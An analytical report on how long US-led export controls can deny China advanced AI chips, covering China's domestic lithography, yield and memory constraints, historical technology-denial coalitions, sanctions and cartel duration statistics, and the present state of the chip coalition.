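The EUV prototype that Reuters revealed in December 2025, built in a Shenzhen laboratory, has yet to make a chip. Its main weakness is optics, because the team building it has struggled to obtain mirrors comparable to Zeiss's. The team has salvaged parts from older ASML machines and used restricted components from Nikon and Canon. These parts are good enough for a prototype, but second-hand parts couldn't supply a production line that makes dozens of machines a year.

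In October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source at a Shanghai trade fair. According to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026), the company claims that 90% of the system is domestic, and exhibition staff said mass production was three to five years away. That estimate covers only the light source, so a complete EUV machine would take longer.

Langdao's prototype EUV light source produces 15 watts. ASML's production sources deliver about 600, and a group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100, according to Tom's Hardware. The photoresist needs a certain dose of light, so a 15-watt source would take about 40 times as long as ASML's to expose a wafer, all else equal. A fab also needs the source to run reliably for months. *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026) cites a company product page that lists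 more than 100 hours (about four days) of continuous operation, but EconoTimes could not confirm that the listed model was the one on display.

Domestic immersion DUV is further along. Potkin (2026) reported for Reuters in July 2026 that Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company that took in teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE, had started production. It delivered its first five machines that month, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China's DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026) cites a later Financial Times report that Yuliangsheng's target was 12 machines by the end of the year. The two figures may count some of the same machines, since the companies share staff. By comparison, ASML deploys about 130 immersion machines in a typical year.

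Chinese fabs are still testing domestic lithography machines on simpler chips, and SMIC continues to rely on ASML for production. Nobody has published the new machines' speed or how accurately they align chip layers. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites the Financial Times's finding that Yuliangsheng uses Zeiss projection lenses, although Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. The lenses may have come from the second-hand market.

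SMEE claimed in November that more than 90% of the key components in its front-end machines were domestic, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). The remaining parts may be the hardest to replace, so SMEE may be less than 90% of the way to independence.

The start of production changes the AI Futures Project's forecast only a little. The Financial Times compared Yuliangsheng's machine to ASML's NXT:1950i, which shipped in 2009 by the AI Futures Project's dates. If China started producing an equivalent in 2026, it is 17 years behind ASML. Adding 17 years to ASML's milestones of 2015 and 2018 gives 2032 and 2035, one year earlier than the original range.

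Adoption by fabs could bring the date forward more. A Bernstein analyst quoted by Stanciuc said that a prototype achieves nothing on its own, and that Huawei is now coordinating the suppliers and customers the effort needs. Tom's Hardware reports that since the end of 2025, Beijing has required fabs to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from domestic companies. In 2025 the domestic share was 35% overall but only 18% in lithography, where the domestic machines were mostly for older chips and packaging. The rule gives the new machines customers, and with them the testing that SMEE's earlier machine never got. It could also lower the fabs' output while engineers fix the machines' problems.

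### Yield and memory

Even with enough lithography machines, China would have to turn wafers into working AI chips. SMIC's most advanced process, N+3, is good enough for Huawei's phone chips. But TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* concludes that N+3 won't be viable for data-centre chips, because DUV's limits and the newness of the process will cause low yields on larger dies.

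A larger die is more likely to contain a defect. In a simple model, the share of working dies is

yield = *e*^(−*D* × *A*),

where *D* is the number of defects per square centimetre and *A* is the area of the die. Suppose *D* is 0.3. A phone chip of 1 cm² would have a yield of 74%. A die of 26 by 33 mm, the largest that a lithography machine can normally print, would have a yield of 8%. Reducing *D* to 0.1 would raise these figures to 90% and 42%, so fixing defects would increase the output of large dies about fivefold without any new machines.

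Each additional exposure is another chance for a defect. American Affairs reports that SMIC has pushed its ASML machines beyond their intended capabilities to make Huawei's designs, often with low and inconsistent yields. Designers can reduce the problem by joining several smaller dies in one package. Huawei has already moved from one die to two in its Ascend AI chips, according to Patel.

High-bandwidth memory is another limit, because ordinary memory is a poor substitute. Patel calculates that one stack of the latest high-bandwidth memory transfers about 2.5 terabytes a second, while ordinary memory taking up the same length of the chip's edge transfers 64 to 128 gigabytes. Much of a processor that relied on ordinary memory would sit idle, because data would arrive 20 to 40 times more slowly.

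Chinese companies have been able to use stockpiled high-bandwidth memory. If each AI chip needs eight stacks, the 7 million stacks that Samsung shipped in December 2024 would supply about 875,000 chips. Once the stockpile runs out, China would have to smuggle memory or make its own. High-bandwidth memory takes three to four times as much wafer area as ordinary memory for the same capacity, so memory makers would have to build more fabs or make less memory for phones and computers. The Chinese memory maker CXMT is among the companies due to receive Aishengna's first DUV machines, which could eventually ease this limit too.

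These problems help explain why China makes so few AI chips now, and why Huawei's capacity may fall by more than half relative to Nvidia's between 2025 and 2027. Even with that relative decline, Huawei's capacity would grow about 2.5-fold over those two years if Nvidia's grew sixfold.

### Making many chips without EUV

China could become a large producer of AI chips years before it has EUV machines, because DUV machines can already make 7 nm chips. Fortune (2026) reports that Huawei has also filed patents on quadruple patterning, a way of etching lines several times to fit more transistors on a chip.

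Domestic machines could help before they can print the finest features, because many layers of an advanced chip need less precision. If fabs used domestic machines for those layers and for older kinds of chip, they could save their ASML machines for the hardest layers of AI chips. This would increase 7 nm output before China reached the AI Futures Project's DUV milestone.

Once domestic lithography machines can do 7 nm work, China might not need many of them. Suppose it had 20, the number planned for 2027, and each could expose 140 wafers an hour for 18 hours a day. If a 7 nm wafer needed 50 exposures, the machines could process about 1,000 wafers a day, or 370,000 a year. With 60 large dies on each wafer and a yield of 10%, that would be 2.2 million working dies a year. The first domestic machines are unlikely to be this good, but once they are, memory and yield could limit output more than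 the number of machines.

The resulting chips would be worse than Nvidia's. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out in his interview with Dylan Patel that Nvidia's newer B100 performs only about three times as many operations a second as its 7 nm A100 in the same number format. Dylan Patel replied that this understates the difference, because developers run large models on many chips at once and lose time moving data between them. Nvidia's Blackwell chips are about 20 times as fast as its previous generation, Hopper, when running Chinese models at high speed, even though both use the same manufacturing node. Better networking and design explain much of that gain, and Chinese designers could reproduce some of it at 7 nm.

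China could make up for part of the remaining difference by using more chips and electricity, if it has enough memory. It is also spending heavily on fabs. TrendForce reports that Goldman Sachs expects Chinese spending on chipmaking equipment to rise from $44.3 billion in 2026 to $60.7 billion in 2028.

Efforts to deny China large numbers of chips could therefore stop working once it makes its own DUV machines, well before it makes its own EUV machines. The AI Futures Project's ranges imply that China would reach commercial 7 nm production on its own machines six to 12 years after 2026. If Patel and UBS are right about DUV, China could have its own DUV machines in two to five years, though fabs would need more time to get good yields from them. Patel thinks that US companies are pulling ahead for now, but that China could eventually produce more compute than the United States and its allies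 if advanced AI takes long enough to arrive, perhaps until 2035.

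## How long have past coalitions kept technology from a rival?

China may need until the 2030s to make advanced chips on its own machines. For the chokepoint to hold until then, suppliers would also have to keep turning down sales. Governments have tried before to keep rivals from buying computers, nuclear technology, rocket engines and other goods.

How long a coalition formally lasts may not show how long it kept anything from its target. The European Union has had an arms embargo on China since 1989, but GIGA (2019), a German research institute, reports that the embargo has practically no effect on arms sales. A country may also go without a technology for decades because the technology is hard to copy, even if the controls leak.

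| Attempt to deny technology | How long it formally lasted | How long the target went without |
|---|---|---|
| CoCom, the Western controls on the Soviet bloc | 45 years (1949–1994) | Over 40 years for advanced computers in large numbers; until the early 1980s for certain machine tools |
| The stricter Western list for China | 5 years (1952–1957) | Less than 5 years, since China could get goods through the Soviet bloc |
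| US sanctions on the Soviet gas pipeline | 11 months (1981–1982) | A few months at most |
| US monopoly on the atomic bomb | 80 years so far (secrecy laws since 1946) | 4 years (1945–1949) |
| UN embargo on Iraq | 13 years (1990–2003) | About 12 years for rebuilding its banned weapons programmes |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 51 years so far (since 1975) | 10–15 years for Pakistan; until 2006 for North Korea |
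| Missile Technology Control Regime | 39 years so far (since 1987) | About 20 years for an Indian rocket engine; little or no time for North Korea |
| Western arms embargoes on China, for jet engines | 37 years so far (since 1989) | About 20 years for a modern fighter engine of its own, though Russia sold it engines |

The right-hand column is much rougher than the middle one. It also doesn't measure how long the controls delayed each target, because some targets would have needed most of that time anyway.

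### CoCom and the Soviet bloc

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, started work in January 1950 and had 15 members by 1953, including Japan and most of Western Europe. The US Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979) describes CoCom as an informal arrangement without a treaty. Members had to agree unanimously on exceptions, but CoCom couldn't punish a member that broke the rules.

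At first, the United States could use aid to pressure its allies. It gave Western Europe $6.3 billion in 1949, when Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe was worth only $1.8 billion. By 1955 aid had fallen to $2.0 billion and that trade had grown to $2.5 billion. CoCom lasted almost 40 more years without this leverage, which suggests its members saw some value in it themselves.

CoCom also lasted because it stopped blocking much of what it had first tried to deny. By one estimate, the embargo list fell from 285 items in January 1952 to 118 in July 1958, and stood at 149 in 1976. The otherwise banned sales that CoCom approved as exceptions grew from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. The United States, which wanted the strictest embargo, made about half the requests for exceptions, possibly because it was the preferred or only supplier of many computers.

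In *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, Galeev and Sastry conclude that CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes", despite constant smuggling. Soviet buyers obtained Western semiconductors between 1977 and 1980 and a VAX computer in 1983, both of which helped Soviet missile and aerospace designers. But the Soviet Union used its smuggled machines badly. A truck factory, the state tourism operator and the Soviet Olympic Committee might all try to buy the same IBM computer, often outbidding one another. The Soviet Union therefore caused some of its own lag in computing, so the delay due to CoCom was shorter than the full lag.

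The most notorious leak involved machine tools. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian firm, sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling equipment that was clearly on CoCom's list. Norway's trade ministry recorded it as spare parts for a civilian plant, while Japan's registered it as an older model. The suppliers were still adjusting the software at Soviet sites in 1984. The equipment gave the Soviet navy quieter propellers, and Mastanduno (2025) writes that NATO found Soviet submarines much harder to track.

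The United States sanctioned Kongsberg and banned imports of Toshiba products. According to Galeev and Sastry, no other evasion of CoCom's controls provoked a strong US response, and this one did partly because Americans were already worried about Japanese competition.

One sale did so much damage because a milling machine can keep shaping propellers for years. A smuggled computer, by contrast, soon falls behind the newest models. Today, lithography machines are like the milling machine in this respect, and AI chips are like the computer.

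### When the allies wanted to sell

CoCom's China list was much less durable. In 1949 a US policy paper, NSC 41, advised against severe restrictions on China, partly because allies were unlikely to join. ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America* notes that NSC 41 treated British support as essential. After China entered the Korean War, the allies set up a special committee, ChinCom, to enforce tighter controls on China than on the Soviet Union. But the Soviet bloc could buy goods that the West refused to sell to China and pass them on.

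After the war, pressure to relax the list came mainly from Britain, Japan, France and West Germany, and a CIA paper attributes much of it to commercial interests. The allies began by using exceptions. *Memorandum From the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Economic Affairs (Kalijarvi)* reported in 1957 that requests to ship embargoed goods to China had risen from $3 million in 1954 to $10 million in 1955 and over $79 million in 1956. The United States had blocked every attempt to revise the list itself, but the growing use of exceptions weakened it each year.

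Britain's ambassador warned Washington in April 1957 that Parliament was losing patience. *Letter From the British Ambassador (Caccia)* quotes a motion deploring the damage to British exports, which over 100 members from both sides of the House of Commons had backed. By early June, Britain had ended its extra restrictions on trade with China, as a minister confirmed in Parliament (Hansard, 1957). Other allies followed, and although the United States kept its total embargo until 1971, China could buy from almost every other country during those 14 years.

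The gas pipeline sanctions ended even sooner, in less than a year. In December 1981, after Poland's government declared martial law, the Reagan administration banned US companies from supplying equipment for a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. In June 1982 it extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to European firms that used US designs under licence. Britain, France, Italy and West Germany told their companies to honour their contracts. Reagan lifted the sanctions that November, and the pipeline was delivering gas to France by early 1984.

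The June order was especially unpopular because it cancelled contracts that firms had already signed. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) uses the order as an example of what to avoid, because it left suppliers with unsold stock and made future customers wary of buying from them.

In both cases the allies disagreed with Washington about the aim as well as the cost. Several thought China should face the same export rules as the Soviet Union, and West European governments wanted Soviet gas. CoCom's core list lasted longer because most members agreed that the goods on it were dangerous to sell.

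### Technologies that are hard to copy

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own four years later, in August 1949. US intelligence had thought the most likely date was mid-1953. The monopoly depended on secrecy and on an Anglo-American attempt to buy up the best known uranium deposits. Spies gave the Soviet Union a detailed design. Uranium was less rare than the Americans had hoped, so it wasn't a chokepoint, and Soviet engineers found enough at home, in occupied Germany and in Eastern Europe.

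Controls on nuclear exports have worked better since. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members, began meeting in 1975, the year after India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor. Pakistan still built enrichment centrifuges, using parts from European firms and designs that A. Q. Khan had taken from a Dutch employer. It could probably make a weapon by the late 1980s and tested several in 1998. Most countries have never built a nuclear weapon, but most never seriously tried, so it is hard to say how much export controls contributed.

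The Missile Technology Control Regime, which the G7 countries founded in 1987, has a similarly mixed record. North Korea, which never joined, developed missiles from Soviet designs and sold them to Iran and Pakistan. But in 1993 Russia gave in to US pressure and withdrew its offer to teach India how to make cryogenic rocket engines, which burn extremely cold liquid hydrogen and oxygen. Russia sold India a few finished engines instead, and India didn't successfully fly one of its own until January 2014, 21 years later.

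Jet engines took China even longer. CoCom's industrial list of civilian goods with military uses included them, but Britain made an exception in 1975 and licensed China to build the Rolls-Royce Spey, a fighter engine. Even with drawings and training from Rolls-Royce, China took until the early 2000s to produce it entirely by itself. Chinese engineers began work on a more modern engine, the WS-10, in the late 1980s, and it reached fighter squadrons in large numbers around 2010. Turbine blades work in gas hotter than their melting point, so makers must master casting, cooling and coating techniques that drawings don't fully explain.

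During those decades, however, China could fly fighters with Russian engines. Its C919 airliner entered service in 2023 with engines from CFM, a US–French company. China lacked the know-how for a generation but never ran short of engines. If ASML and its allies refuse to sell lithography machines, China cannot turn to another supplier as it turned to Russia for engines.

Denial can also outlast a coalition's unity, as it did with the UN embargo on Iraq. The embargo began in 1990 with nearly universal support, and its later purpose was to deprive Iraq of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Hufbauer and colleagues say the coalition had major splits by 1999. But after the 2003 invasion, US inspectors found that Iraq had not rebuilt its weapons programmes. The embargo was only part of the reason, because UN inspectors had destroyed much of the equipment in the 1990s.

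### What larger datasets show

Individual cases can be cherry-picked, so it helps to look at studies of many cases. Hufbauer and colleagues cover 174 sanctions cases begun between 1914 and 2000. Sanctions that at least partly achieved their aim lasted 4.4 years on average, and those that failed lasted 8.4. In the category closest to chip controls, attempts to weaken a country's military potential, the averages were 6.2 and 11.7 years.

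Unsuccessful sanctions last longer partly because governments drop sanctions once they have what they want but are reluctant to admit failure. Targets also hold out longer when another major power helps them. Those cases averaged more than 13 years, compared with under six for the rest. But time also helps the target, because it can find new suppliers. Hufbauer adds in *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed* (2014) that public support tends to fade the longer sanctions last, particularly when a coalition has imposed them.

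Most of these sanctions aimed to change a government's behaviour, but chip controls can work simply by preventing the chips from arriving. The duration figures are therefore more relevant here than the success rates.

Other datasets give quite different averages:

- The TIES database covers 1,412 cases between 1945 and 2005. Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014), in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005*, report a mean of 2.43 years for cases with a known end date. Most are much shorter, according to Game Theory 101's *The TIES Database*, which says that episodes tend to last less than a year. But 40% of the cases are threats that nobody carried out, and almost half are ordinary trade disputes.
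- GIGA's data on 292 cases since 1990 give averages of eight years for US sanctions, seven for those of the UN, six for the EU and five for regional organisations.
- Kwon, Nagengast and colleagues (2026), in *From imposition to lifting*, give an average of about 5.5 years in the Global Sanctions Database. They also estimate that complete trade sanctions eliminated 58% of trade between the countries involved, so a lot of trade carried on despite a total ban.

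GIGA found that fewer than half of sanctions ended because the target made meaningful concessions. Others ended when costs mounted or a new government took over. When several senders had sanctions on the same country, they lifted them in the same year less than a third of the time. One country leaving early may only weaken ordinary sanctions, but it could end a chokepoint if that country can supply everything the target needs.

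Attia and Grauvogel (2023), in *International Sanctions Termination, 1990–2018*, studied 399 cases and found that sanctions lasted significantly longer when the senders changed their goals or invested in monitoring. Sanctions were shorter when the conditions for lifting them were clear.

### What cartels add

A cartel is also a group of suppliers in which each member could gain by breaking the agreement. In the standard model, a firm stays in the cartel if it expects to earn more by cooperating than by undercutting the others once and then facing open competition.

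*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) examined 81 international cartels that US or EU authorities had caught since 1990. They lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of seven and a standard deviation of 5.8. Just under 10% lasted two years or less. Connor (2011) found a mean of 6.8 years and a median of 4.8 in a different dataset. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2002) reviewed older studies of international cartels, which found average durations between 3.7 and 7.5 years. Roughly half of the cartels in those studies ended within five years, but 12–37% lasted more than ten. Levenstein and Suslow warn that a cartel can survive as an organisation without having much effect on prices, so, as with CoCom, its formal lifespan may overstate how long it was effective.

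Antitrust authorities ended almost 80% of the 81 cartels in the 2010 study, but no such authority threatens a coalition of governments. About a sixth of the cartels broke up on their own because of cheating or outside competition. The cartels lasted a combined 654 years, so about 12% ended in a typical year, but only about 2% ended without the authorities' involvement. The annual risk of a natural breakdown is probably between these two rates, since firms often confessed after a cartel had stopped being profitable.

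Outside competition can break a cartel quickly. China's share of the world market for vitamin B6 rose from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993, and the cartel's members gave up. But vitamins are far easier to make than lithography machines.

A third of the cartels compensated members whose sales fell short of their agreed share, and these cartels were significantly less likely to break up. Cartels that punished cheating were more likely to collapse, although this may be because only unstable cartels needed to punish anyone. Hufbauer and colleagues similarly conclude that, with sanctions, forcing allies to cooperate through laws that apply in their territory seldom works. Suppliers' governments might therefore be more likely to keep cooperating if those that gain most from denying a rival the technology helped to pay for the others' lost sales.

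Cartel members make money by restricting supply, whereas members of a chip coalition lose money by refusing to sell. This difference makes cartel durations too optimistic a guide to how long a chip coalition would last. But a coalition's rules are easier to enforce, because governments can openly fine or jail exporters who break them, while a cartel has to operate in secret.

### Why the famous cases mislead

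People who discuss export controls usually cite CoCom, which lasted 45 years. Few people remember a coalition that fell apart in six months, and one that never formed may leave little record, so the well-known cases may overstate how long coalitions tend to last. Morgan and colleagues point out a similar problem in early research on sanctions, which concentrated on cases that were prominent because they had gone on so long without success.

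Looking at the coalitions that exist today produces the same bias. Suppose governments start two coalitions every year, one that lasts two years and one that lasts 40. Half of all coalitions are then short-lived. But at any given time, two short-lived coalitions and 40 long-lived ones exist, so 95% of existing coalitions are long-lived.

The cartel data have this bias too, because investigators are less likely to catch a cartel that lasts only a few months. The TIES sanctions average is biased in the other direction, because it leaves out cases that haven't ended, and some of those are very old.

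CoCom's members disbanded it in 1994 because its target, the Soviet Union, had dissolved in 1991. Nobody knows how much longer CoCom would have lasted if the Soviet Union had survived.

### The odds of lasting

If a coalition has the same chance *h* of breaking down each year, its chance of surviving for *T* years is

(1 − *h*)ᵀ.

With a 10% risk, the coalition has a 90% chance of surviving the first year, 81% of surviving two and 73% of surviving three.

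| Yearly risk of breakdown | 3 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 60% | 36% |
| 10% | 73% | 35% | 12% |
| 20% | 51% | 11% | 1% |

The average lifespan is about 1/*h* years, so each dataset's average gives a rough yearly risk. The Global Sanctions Database's average of 5.5 years implies a yearly risk of 18%. The 81 cartels' average of 8.1 years implies 12%, and the 11.7 years for failed attempts at military impairment implies 9%. The TIES average implies 41%, but that dataset includes many minor disputes and empty threats.

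A coalition with several indispensable members is more likely to fail than any one of them is to leave. If five suppliers each have an independent 2% chance of leaving in a given year, and any departure would end the denial, the chance of it ending that year is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. In practice, a departure might not end the denial if the other countries still control a step that the target can't replace.

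Uncertainty about *h*, the yearly risk that a coalition ends, raises the estimated chance that it lasts a long time. Suppose *h* is equally likely to be 5% or 20%. The chance of lasting 20 years is 36% in the first case and 1% in the second, which averages to about 18%. Using the average risk of 12.5% would give only 7%. Each year the coalition survives also makes the lower risk more likely.

The formula covers the suppliers' decisions but not the target's own progress. If there is a 35% chance that the suppliers hold out for ten years and a 50% chance that China still can't make what it needs by then, the chance that denial lasts ten years is about 17%, assuming the two are independent. They probably aren't, because suppliers have less reason to give up sales of something that the target is about to produce anyway. Progress in China could therefore also weaken the coalition. When the United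 States reviewed CoCom's list, its experts considered whether neutral or Communist countries could already make an item.

### Which cases resemble chips?

No past case combines all four features of chip controls: few suppliers, fast-moving technology, a rich and determined target, and large lost sales.

Of the past cases, CoCom's controls on computers involved the most similar technology. The United States and its allies led a field that was changing quickly, and a smuggled machine was soon out of date. But refusing to sell cost them little. The Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* notes that the controls were more effective because the two blocs traded so little. Today's big chip toolmakers rely heavily on sales to China. China also has advantages the Soviet Union mostly lacked. Galeev and Sastry note that it can retaliate by withholding rare earth minerals, has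 companies that sell worldwide, and has recruited specialists from ASML and TSMC.

The China list and the pipeline sanctions are better guides to how allies behave when they have a lot of business to lose. In one respect, though, they probably understate how well chip controls could hold. Many countries could supply the goods on the China list, and European firms could build most of the pipeline equipment. A single government can block sales of EUV machines, and buyers have no other supplier.

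Jet engines are the closest parallel for chipmaking machines, since few companies can build either and much of the skill isn't written down. China has spent decades developing jet engines, despite having plenty of money and a Rolls-Royce licence. However, it could always buy engines from someone else, so it may have tried less hard than it now does with lithography. The Soviet atomic bomb shows what a government can do when it treats a technology as a matter of survival, although the Soviet Union needed only a few bombs at first, while China would need millions of chips.

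These cases suggest that a coalition controlling chips would last less than CoCom's 45 years but more than the 11 months in the pipeline case. A reasonable judgement is that the coalition as a whole has a 5–20% chance of collapsing each year, with 10% as a rough middle. Single items are likely to leak sooner, as the milling machines did. At 10% a year, the coalition would have about an even chance of lasting until 2033, which is earlier than most of the AI Futures Project's range for 7 nm production on Chinese machines.

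## How firm is the present chip coalition?

The estimate that the chip coalition has an even chance of lasting until 2033 is based on other coalitions, but this one also has a short record of its own. It has no founding treaty, and its members joined at different times.

### The age of each part

| Control | Start | Age in December 2026 | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch block on EUV machines | 2019 | About 7 years | No EUV machine has reached China |
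| US rules on AI chips and chipmaking tools | October 2022 | 4 years 2 months | Nvidia's best chips remain banned, but Washington has eased limits on weaker ones |
| Japanese rules on chipmaking tools | July 2023 | 3 years 5 months | In force |
| Dutch rules on immersion DUV machines | September 2023 | 3 years 3 months | In force, but ASML can still sell China an older model |
| US rule on high-bandwidth memory | December 2024 | 2 years | In force; binds Samsung and SK Hynix |
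| US rule on rented compute | November 2026 | Under a month | Existing data centres have until February 2027 to get a licence |

Japan took nine months to follow the US rules of October 2022 and the Netherlands took 11, so all three countries have restricted exports of chipmaking tools for only a little over three years. South Korea's part in the coalition rests mainly on US law, which lets Washington restrict Samsung's and SK Hynix's memory because the companies make it with US technology. Taiwan is in a similar position, although it added Huawei and SMIC to its own export blacklist in June 2025.

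### What the suppliers lose

China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025 (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026), and ASML expects that share to fall to about 20% in 2026 (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). The Netherlands therefore has less to lose than it did a year ago, but tighter rules could still put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk (IO+, *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act*, 2026).

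Nvidia may have more at stake than ASML. The investment bank Jefferies forecasts that the new rule on rented compute could cost Nvidia $44–62 billion in data-centre revenue next year, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). That is five to seven times ASML's maximum exposure. Nvidia expects orders from other customers to make up for the loss, because demand for its newest chips exceeds supply. ASML would find it harder to replace Chinese buyers of its older machines.

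### Washington's reversals

The United States leads the coalition but has changed its policy the most. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the export limits. It allowed them again three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, if the US government received 25% of the proceeds.

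In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export control agency, told Congress that exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler pressed staff to speed up approvals. The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company could buy up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China.

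Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the third quarter, then stopped shipping them in November. If each H200 cost $30,000, that quarter's sales came to 80,000 chips. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, so this is two and a half times the number needed to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in three months.

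China itself kept the total down by refusing most H200 deliveries. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher quoted by Technopolis News, thinks Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips. Beijing could therefore have ended much of the denial of chips by changing its policy while the H200 licences were available.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that these reversals make it hard for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan to plan. The reversals also weaken Washington's case to its allies, because a Dutch minister can reasonably ask why ASML should give up sales of older machines when Nvidia was selling H200s a few weeks earlier.

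### The dispute over the MATCH Act

The MATCH Act, a bill that members of both US parties introduced in April 2026, would give allies 150 days to bring their rules on chipmaking tools, including servicing, into line with US rules. The Commerce Department would then have to impose US controls on equipment from any country that hadn't done so.

Stanciuc reports that a Dutch foreign ministry spokesperson called such measures "unacceptable between partners". The Netherlands objects partly because it wants to set its own export rules. The EU's trade commissioner has also said that allies should agree on restrictions through consultation.

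Congressional leaders want to attach the MATCH Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported on 3 December that the Senate Banking chair supports the plan. Negotiators had already softened the MATCH Act's ban on servicing restricted machines, so ASML could apply for US permission to service them. Senator Ruben Gallego thinks the act is too broad and might have to wait until next year, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026), and the Dutch trade minister arranged a trip to Washington to lobby against it.

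ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, agrees with CSET that limiting sales makes Chinese rivals build their own tools faster, although ASML has billions of dollars at stake. But China's ambitions don't depend on the controls. According to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a roadmap for Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from 2015, included targets for domestic immersion DUV machines before 2025 and domestic EUV machines before 2030. China missed the first target by more than a year, despite the extra demand that the controls created.

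### Chinese retaliation

China refines nearly all the world's gallium and most of its rare earths, which go into some chips and the magnets in precision machines. It began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023, within weeks of the Japanese tool controls. In December 2024 it banned sales of both metals to the United States, a day after Washington announced the memory rule.

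China's strongest response came in October 2025, when it announced sweeping controls on rare earths. The United States had just extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. In November, about six weeks after that extension, China got the United States to suspend it for a year and suspended its own new controls for the same period.

Fear of retaliation may also slow enforcement. In November 2026, Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on a suspected smuggler to avoid a "blow up" with China (Tang, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). Beijing has already denounced the three bills in Congress as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, July 2026).

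### What keeps the allies in

The main reason is that US technology is used almost everywhere in the supply chain. ASML bought Cymer, the Californian company that makes its light sources, in 2013, so its machines depend on American parts. Under the US foreign direct product rule, Washington can require a licence for goods made abroad if their makers used certain US technology. *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* (Chiu, 2026) argues that existing US rules already let Washington restrict servicing in China. If so, the Netherlands wouldn't regain full control of ASML's exports even if the MATCH Act failed.

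South Korea is also exposed because Samsung and SK Hynix run large memory fabs in China that need US tools. In August 2025 Washington announced that it would withdraw the companies' standing permission to import those tools, and it then approved imports for 2026 only. Having to ask each year gives both companies a strong reason to obey the memory rule.

Taiwan, Japan and South Korea also rely on US military support, and the Netherlands is a member of NATO. These ties give their governments a reason not to break with the US for the sake of tool sales, though a weaker one if they doubt that Washington would honour its commitments. Chatham House advises middle powers to be careful about relying on AI infrastructure they don't control.

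TSMC's commercial interests align with US policy. The company reports that North American customers provided about 70% of its revenue in 2024 and Chinese customers about 11%. ASML's interests are more mixed, because it wants Chinese sales but fears a Chinese competitor. Tom's Hardware reported that ASML's market value fell by roughly $44 billion on the news that China had begun making immersion DUV machines.

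Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) point out that ASML gives Europe great leverage over the chip supply chain. US chip companies need ASML's EUV machines as much as ASML needs American light sources, so Washington would hurt itself if it carried out its most severe threats.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Researchers can't count smuggled chips directly, so they extrapolate from the deals that reporters and prosecutors uncover, which gives their estimates wide ranges. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

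The Financial Times found, from contracts, company filings and interviews, that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips reached China in three months of 2025. At $50,000 a chip, that is 20,000 chips, or 80,000 a year at that rate. This is a minimum, since the newspaper could count only the sales it found, and it is well within the range for 2024.

Governments can be slow to act on suspected smuggling. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Tang reports that the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, but Nvidia didn't stop selling to Megaspeed until June 2025. Singapore has investigated whether servers declared for Malaysia were sent on elsewhere. Neither Singapore nor Malaysia belongs to the supplier coalition, but the controls on finished chips depend on their customs officers.

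Chinese companies don't have to smuggle chips to use them. Until November 2026 they could rent computing power from data centres abroad, because US controls covered shipping chips but not remote access to them. Their foreign subsidiaries may also have been able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a licence for 18 months, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). BIS said in May 2026 that the subsidiaries needed a licence, and Trump officials disputed whether the loophole had ever existed.

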